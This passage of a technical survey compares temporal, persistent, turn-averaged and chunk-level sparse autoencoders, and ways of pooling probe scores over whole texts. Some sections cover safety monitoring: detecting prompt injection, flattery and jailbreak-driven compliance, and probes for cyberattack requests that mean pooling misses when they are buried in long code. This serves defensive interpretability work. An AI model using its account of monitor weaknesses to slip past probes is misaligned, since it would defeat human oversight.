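The predicted part supplied 74–81% of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the new part. This is probably because the predicted part covers what hardly changes between vectors, which adds length but little variance. When Lubana and colleagues trained a version with only the predicted part, it explained 29–40% of the variance. The projection, which could choose up to 500 coefficients separately for every vector, explained 80%.

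To test what the codes represent, they used a Fourier transform to split the vectors of short stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They then compared the similarities between tokens in each code with those in each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
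| Temporal Feature Analysis, predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, new | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The standard autoencoder favours fast changes but still captures some slow ones. The predicted code scores high partly because it is a weighted average over many earlier positions, and such an average changes slowly whatever it represents.

The tests on stories help interpret the average. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and labelled the boundaries. Predicted codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Codes from standard autoencoders showed little of this difference, and clustering them tended to group repeated words, such as every "and", instead of passages.

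Garden-path sentences lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between subject and verb was almost the same in both versions for the predicted codes, but varied greatly for the standard codes. In individual examples, clustering the predicted codes also grouped the words by the correct structure.

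These results are weak evidence that the predicted code contains the correct structure. The vector at "man" depends only on "The old man", so nothing computed from it and earlier vectors can reflect the words that resolve the ambiguity. A code that averages over the sentence so far would also be expected to produce stable similarities.

Interventions provide better evidence. In the task where the model infers a grid of words from context, replacing one word's predicted code with another's changed the model's next word to fit the grid for four of nine words. No standard autoencoder allowed such edits.

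The advantage may also depend on the layer. The main experiments used layers near the middle of each model, but at layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need, and that standard autoencoders may make the right assumptions there.

### Aligning features across adjacent tokens

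Bhalla and colleagues change only the training loss. Their temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information, such as the subject of a text, and leaves 80% for local details. The loss trains the high-level features to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, and all the features together to reconstruct it fully.

An additional loss encourages the high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next. Each training batch contains pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations of the second token in pair $i$ and those of the first token in pair $j$. The term for pair $i$ is then

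$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ii}}\Big).$$

The loss averages these terms over the batch and adds the same quantity with the two positions swapped. Each term compares a token with its own neighbour and with neighbours from other examples in the batch. In a batch of two examples, if a token's similarity is 0.9 with its own neighbour and 0.1 with the other one, its term is 0.37. If the high-level features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when features are stable within a text but differ between texts.

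In Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a BatchTopK autoencoder, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 76%. Linear probes on the temporal features were significantly better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Steering the model's writing with the high-level features also gave a better balance between changing the subject and keeping the text coherent.

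The information that the features capture depends partly on how far back the experimenter looks for a token's neighbour. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token in Pythia-160M with a random one from up to about 25 positions back, instead of the adjacent one, probe accuracy for the source question rose by 0.11 and accuracy for parts of speech fell by 0.10.

The temporal SAE uses the neighbouring vector only in its training loss, and once trained it still encodes one vector at a time. Its better performance on subject and source therefore comes from information already in the single vector. This shows that the standard loss did too little to favour features for that information.

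When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features from an earlier passage kept firing in a later one. The encoder has no memory to carry them over, so the earlier passage probably left traces in the later vectors.

### Learning a timescale for each feature

Persistent SAEs, which Luo and colleagues introduced in July 2026, do carry information from one position to the next. At each position $t$, an ordinary sparse encoder gives every feature an activation $a_t$. The method then updates a running state for that feature,

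$$h_t = a_t + \lambda_j\,(h_{t-1} - a_t),$$

and reconstructs the vector from the states of all features. Here $\lambda_j$ is not a penalty but the learned persistence of feature $j$, between 0 and 0.999.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 at one token and 0 afterwards. With $\lambda_j = 0.13$, its state is 0.87 at that token and 0.11 at the next, so it behaves almost like a standard feature. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, its state starts at only 0.10 but is still 0.09 one token later. A slow feature like this one needs repeated activation to build up a large state.

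The loss contains only reconstruction error and the usual sparsity mechanism, with no reward for smoothness, so training can show how much memory helps reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, the median persistence was about 0.13, and only the slowest 5% of features exceeded about 0.44. When all features had to share one persistence value, it settled near 0.04.

Most features therefore gain little from memory in this model, which fits the small improvement from adding earlier activations to a standard autoencoder. Persistent features also start slowly, which may discourage high values. Larger models had slower features, and the median rose to 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

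Slow features have smooth states by construction, because the update scales down every change. On a measure of sudden changes in Gemma-2-2B, where lower is smoother, the slowest 1% of features scored 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. The slow features' activations scored 0.26 before averaging, so their smoothness comes entirely from the running state.

Luo and colleagues tested whether these states help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or web page. They used Gemma-2-2B as an outside monitor, giving it records of another model's work to read. Fast features and standard autoencoders gave the strongest signal at the end of the suspicious text, but slow features retained a clearer signal than the others up to 350 tokens later.

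Memory alone probably does not explain this. One of the slowest Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list has a persistence of 0.92, so unless it fires again, only about 1.5% of its state remains after 50 tokens ($0.92^{50} \approx 0.015$). Luo and colleagues also think renewed activation contributes, because the model's later vectors still contain information about the earlier text.

### A comparison with equal training

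Luo and colleagues trained all three alternatives and a standard autoencoder on about 500 million tokens each, with 16,384 features. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The interpretability score rates a language model's descriptions of the features:

| Method | Variance explained | Interpretability score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.87 | 75.5 |
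| Temporal SAE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 75.5 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.62 | 0.78 (new code only) | 1,111.6 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.85 | 75.5 |

The low result for Temporal Feature Analysis conflicts with the finding by Lubana and colleagues that it matched standard autoencoders. They trained on a billion tokens, twice as many as were used for the low result, and the method may need the additional data because it has 15 times the parameters. Each group also had more reason to tune its own method. Still, none of the alternatives clearly improves reconstruction, so the case for them depends on what researchers can learn from their features.

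A further experiment by Luo and colleagues separates access to context from the way features organise it. They took a trained BatchTopK autoencoder and replaced its activations with running averages, using a persistence of 0.9 for every feature. A linear probe then had to identify the current subject in spliced exam questions. On the measure they used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Codes | Score with 0.5% of features | Score with all features | Variance explained |
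|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, averaged afterwards | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

When all features were available, simple averaging gave the best result. The standard codes therefore contained information about the subject, in small amounts at many positions. Averaging collected this information but lost detail about individual tokens. Autoencoders that work on averages over chunks or conversation turns use the same effect. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates most of this information in about 80 features, few enough for a researcher to examine one by one.

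## Analysing passages and turns instead of tokens

If a sparse autoencoder has 128 active features per token, a 250-token reply produces 32,000 feature activations. A researcher who wants to know why a chatbot flattered a user has to find the relevant ones. According to Anthropic's notes from June 2026, this is difficult because even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many features are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words.

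One remedy is to analyse a span of tokens, such as a turn (one user message or one model reply), instead of a single position. The usual method is to average the span's vectors. The average has the same number of dimensions as each vector, so an ordinary autoencoder can process it. The 250-token reply then has about 128 active features in total.

### What an average keeps

Suppose one feature responds to a rare name and has a strength of 10 on a single token in a 200-token reply, while another responds to a polite tone and has a strength of 1 on every token.

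| Feature | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Polite tone | 1 | 200 | 1 |

At its peak, the name feature is ten times as strong as the tone feature, but it contributes only a twentieth as much to the mean. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which weakens rapid changes in a signal while keeping slow ones. A mean can also hide a change within the span. If a reply begins by agreeing and ends by refusing, and the vectors for the two attitudes point in opposite directions, they may cancel out.

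The mean does not record which vector came from which position, but it still reflects some word order because each vector already depends on the tokens before it. In the toy model, the embeddings of "river bank" and "bank river" have the same mean, (1.00, 0.50). After the attention step, the means are (2.00, 0.83) and (2.00, 1.25).

### Turn-averaged autoencoders

Der and colleagues trained an autoencoder on such means. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the assistant turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. For a turn $T$ with vectors $x_t$, the mean and the loss are

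$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert^2 .$$

The data contained about 1.58 million turns with 266 million tokens, or roughly 170 tokens per turn. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and 128 were active on average.

In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot has to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. It answers 95, although the correct answer is 88. The active turn-averaged features included one that a language model had described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues also summed each per-token feature's activation over the turn and took the 128 features with the largest sums. These features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none concerned the error.

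The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Der and colleagues found it by browsing held-out turns for instructive contrasts, and the feature's strongest examples were other wrong answers to similar puzzles. If the chatbots in the collection usually got these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle and a feature for the error would have the same strongest examples. Checking whether the feature also activates on a reply with the correct answer, 88, would distinguish the two.

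A broader comparison covered 2,000 held-out turns and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. In the first test, the judge read the descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn from ten candidates. In the second, it read a 24-field summary of the turn, with fields such as topic, tone and intent, and decided which of two feature lists described the turn more completely.

| Features | Correct turn identified | Comparisons won on completeness |
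|---|---|---|
| Per-token, ranked by maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, ranked by sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

General traits describe a turn better than rare words do, even though rare words make it easy to recognise. The second test also favours general features by design, because most fields of the summary cover general properties and the model that wrote it was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn.

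The result also depends on the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons, but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, supplying the beginning of the answer raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%. Der and colleagues regard the 49.1% as a sign that Sonnet judges unreliably in that format. They also measured the similarity between embeddings of the feature descriptions and the summary fields, which needs no judge. Turn-averaged features still scored highest, at 0.663, but summed per-token features were close behind at 0.647.

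Per-token dictionaries do contain features for traits of a whole turn. Der and colleagues had the model write flattering and candid replies, then looked for features that were more active in the flattering ones. They found "Encouraging, validating, and supportive phrases directed at users" in the per-token dictionary and "Compliments, flattery, and praise directed at individuals" in the turn-averaged one. With such a contrast, a researcher can find the trait using either dictionary. The larger unit should help most when the researcher does not know which trait to look for.

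Turn-averaged features can also describe spans much longer than a turn. Der and colleagues applied them to whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of an average training turn. For a paper on rendering grass in 3D scenes, the strongest features included one for computer graphics, which was missing from the per-token list. They reported results for only two documents, chosen from about 50.

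### Tokens and turns in one dictionary

An autoencoder that has learned only from means cannot describe single tokens. The table gives the squared reconstruction error as a share of the squared length of the vectors:

| Autoencoder | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate autoencoders | 0.128 | 0.212 |

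The turn-averaged autoencoder does worse on single tokens than one that always returned zero, which would have an error of 1. The per-token autoencoder also does poorly on means, which differ from all the vectors it was trained on. A mean over 200 tokens contains weak traces of the features of all 200, and 128 active features are too few to capture them.

The nested autoencoder learns both tasks. Its first $h$ features have to reconstruct the mean of the turn, while the whole dictionary has to reconstruct each token:

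$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t)) - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathrm{dec}_h(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})_{1:h}) - \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

Der and colleagues set $h$ to 16,384, half of the dictionary, and weighted the two parts equally ($\alpha = 1$). With these settings, the nested design is nearly as accurate as each specialised autoencoder is on its own task. The last row of the table shows an alternative with one autoencoder for $\bar{x}$ and another for the remainder $x_t - \bar{x}$, each with 64 active features. It was less accurate than the nested design on both tasks.

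The nested features gave accurate reconstructions but not good descriptions. When ranked by their sum over a turn, they won 31.5% of the comparisons on completeness, fewer than ordinary per-token features did. About 99% of the top-ranked features came from the turn-level half, so in this test the design was effectively a turn-averaged dictionary of half the size.

### Attribution graphs with nodes for turns

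An attribution graph shows how features in one run of a model affect one another and the output. Its nodes are active features, and each edge estimates how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. With 128 active features per token in each of four layers, a conversation of 250 tokens needs 128,000 nodes. If the conversation has ten turns and each layer has 128 active features per turn instead of per token, the graph needs only 5,120.

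For a source feature $A$ in turn $T_A$ and a target feature $B$, Der and colleagues define the weight of the edge as

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t).$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at position $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction of $A$, scaled to length 1. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the average input to $B$ over $B$'s turn responds to a small change in the vector at $t$. A turn-averaged feature has the same activation throughout the turn. If that activation is 2 and the product $\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$ averages 0.1, the edge has weight 0.2, however long the turn is.

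The researchers used the method on a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses, then complies, and finally repeats itself. An automatic procedure reduced the full graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and the researchers then assembled a readable part of it by hand. In that part, the path to the repetitive text starts at features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns and passes through a feature for "jailbreak" prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules.

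With per-token features, the same search led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Der and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a per-token feature for adversarial prompts. However, a per-token dictionary they trained for another layer includes the feature "Jailbreak persona tokens in harmful AI roleplay prompts". So the gap may be specific to these dictionaries rather than a general limit of per-token analysis.

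To test the edges, they shifted source features in 300 other conversations and measured the change in the targets. The direction of the change almost always matched the sign of the edge for all three kinds of feature. The size of the change matched less well for turn-averaged features than for the others, and the match got worse in longer conversations. Nested features scored highest and turn-averaged features lowest on two measures of how much of the model's computation the features account for.

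Another test used eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot). Every kind of graph attributed more influence to the relevant paragraph than it did when the question was neutral, but the increases were only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and no kind had a clear advantage. Turn-level graphs are much easier to read, but these tests give no evidence that they are more accurate.

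### Predicting the neighbouring passage

An average keeps any wording that recurs often enough, as well as the subject. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, therefore varied what the autoencoder has to predict. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran the language model separately on two adjacent chunks, A and B. The means of the resulting vectors are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. All three of their autoencoders receive $\mu_A$, but they have different targets:

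| Autoencoder | Target |
|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | $\mu_A$ |
| Cross-Chunk | $\mu_B$ |
| Joint-Chunk | $\mu_A$ from all features, and $\mu_B$ from the first half of them |

A simplified case shows why the target matters. Let $\mu_A = (s, w_A)$ and $\mu_B = (s, w_B)$, where $s$ is the chunks' shared subject and the wording terms $w_A$ and $w_B$ are independent and average zero. To reconstruct $\mu_A$, the features must represent both $s$ and $w_A$. The best prediction of $\mu_B$ from $\mu_A$ is $(s, 0)$, so representing $w_A$ doesn't reduce Cross-Chunk's prediction error. In the real data, an ordinary neural network could predict about 68% of the variance of a neighbour's mean.

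Wang and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base vectors from a billion tokens and compared them with two per-token baselines: a BatchTopK autoencoder and the temporal SAE, which aligns features across adjacent tokens. All had 65,536 features.

Averaging alone doubled the share of high-level features, from 17.2% in the BatchTopK dictionary to 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk dictionary. A language model examined 1,000 random features from each dictionary, with ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a concept and no rule about wording was enough to explain the pattern.

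In a retrieval test, each autoencoder had to find another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates, although the two chunks had few words in common. Cross-Chunk placed the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better baseline. Cross-Chunk has an advantage here because the task closely resembles its training.

Results on 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields separate the two changes more clearly. The first column gives the share of a paper's ten nearest neighbours that come from its own field, and the second shows how often the neighbours' majority gives the right field for papers from 2023 or later:

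| Autoencoder | Neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal SAE | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk does no better than the baselines, while Cross-Chunk scores about four points higher than Mean-Chunk on each measure. Averaging before encoding seems to produce more features that a person would call concepts, but in this test only predicting a neighbour made the codes better at grouping documents by subject.

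### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few tokens. Wang and colleagues tested whether larger units avoid this problem. They studied five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a text abandons a plan because of an obstacle or new information. They selected one backtracking feature from each dictionary and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model rewrote 100 new examples to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these texts, while the feature from each per-token baseline detected under 5%.

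The test was harder for the baselines because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. Nobody rewrote the texts to target the chunk features in the same way. On the original texts, the temporal SAE detected more reasoning than any other autoencoder, averaged over the five kinds.

Wang and colleagues also wrote texts that keep the cue words but contain no reasoning. Their overall score averages the share of cue-free texts a feature detects and the share of cue-only texts it correctly ignores. A feature that never fires would score 50%, and both BatchTopK (46.6%) and the temporal SAE (25.9%) scored lower. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59.2% to 64.0%, a clear improvement but far from reliable detection.

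Part of the difference depends on how an experimenter combines per-token activations. In the main test, a document's score was the feature's highest activation on any token. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with activations averaged over 128-token chunks and a new threshold. The share of texts flagged by the same BatchTopK feature then fell by 31 percentage points for the original backtracking texts, but also by 24 points for the cue-only texts.

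The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues obtained a separate interpretability score by telling the judge to treat each text as an indivisible unit and not to search for a trigger token, which suits features that describe whole chunks. The 34.8% figure comes from a different prompt, but a feature that accurately detects one word fails that test by definition, so the 17.2% for BatchTopK does not mean that its other features are wrong.

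Running each chunk separately keeps information about A out of B's vectors, where it would make the prediction too easy, but it also removes all the text before the chunk. If a chunk begins "He refused", its vectors can't encode who "he" is, while in normal use they could draw on the whole conversation up to that point. The per-token baselines had the same restriction, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but it does not show how any of these features behave late in a long text.

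### Reading a classifier over a whole text

Developers face the same choice when they use probes to monitor a model. A probe with direction $w$ gives each position a score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$, but the monitor needs one verdict for a text of $n$ tokens. There are several ways to combine the scores:

| Method | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
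| Learned weights | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, with $a = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot x_1, \dots, q \cdot x_n)$ |
| Rolling window | Highest mean over any $m$ consecutive tokens |

The learned weights work like an attention head with one fixed query $q$, so training can teach the probe where to look.

The best method depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how often a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Recognising conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences requires information about the whole situation. On real conversations, the best mean probe scored 0.774, the probe with learned weights 0.755, and the two last-token probes about 0.69.

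The order reversed for sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim), with the last-token probe best at 0.879 and the mean probes last. The replies in this dataset followed a template, and the sycophantic and candid versions usually differed only in the final word, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and "... in Kyrgyzstan".

Causal attention makes this dilution exact. If two texts of $n$ tokens differ only in the last one, all their earlier vectors are identical, so the difference between their means is

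$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}' = \frac{1}{n}\,(x_n - x'_n).$$

Averaging the vectors in a 12-token reply shrinks a difference at the last position to a twelfth of its size. The words shared by both replies in a pair still vary from one pair to the next, and this variation can hide the smaller difference. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token can avoid this problem. In one reply, it gave 38% of its weight to the answer token.

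*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, found similar results for serious situations. Learned weights, the mean, and an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight worked best. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout. Taking the maximum came close to the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, probably because specific words revealed the stakes there.

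No single method is best across other tasks either. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in texts, but the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics. Learned weights can also concentrate on too few tokens. When *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) used them to classify short stories, they often concentrated on a single token, though plain averaging also worked poorly.

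Long inputs expose the weaknesses of both the mean and the maximum. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

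| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum, three versions | 0–0.4% | 7.8–82.1% |
| Rolling window with learned weights | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Learned weights, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and the probe with learned weights missed 9.98%, so both can detect the requests but miss them when they are surrounded by code. Using the maximum score instead can cause false alarms on long prompts, because every additional token is another chance of one. If one harmless token in a million had a misleadingly high score, and these errors were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm about 59% of the time.

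A ten-token window is short enough for a short request to fill, and long enough that one stray token can't determine the result by itself. Training the learned weights on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

### Which unit for which question

Researchers also use sentences and whole documents as units. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an autoencoder on one vector per sentence. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) predicts company earnings from conference calls of up to 20,000 tokens by summing each feature's activations over the transcript. This sum also grows with the length of the text, unlike a mean. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) keeps both the mean and the maximum of each feature, separately for a problem and its solution, to preserve both lasting and brief signals.

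The table matches common research questions to units of analysis. The vector at a full stop can represent the whole sentence, but only in models that collect information about the sentence there.

| Research question | Unit | What to examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which information affects the next token, and where is it? | Position | The vector at one position and layer, with patching | Copies of the information at other positions |
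| Has the model joined these fragments into a word or name? | Word | The vector at the last fragment | Meaning that depends on later text |
| What does this sentence claim? | Sentence | The mean over the sentence, or the vector at its full stop | One decisive word, or details outside the summary |
| What tone, intention or persona does this reply have? | Turn | Turn-averaged or nested features | Rare details and changes within the turn |
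| What is this document about? | Whole input | The mean or sum of features | Short passages on other subjects |
| Does this long prompt contain a harmful request? | Whole input | The highest-scoring short window | Harm that is apparent only from distant parts together |
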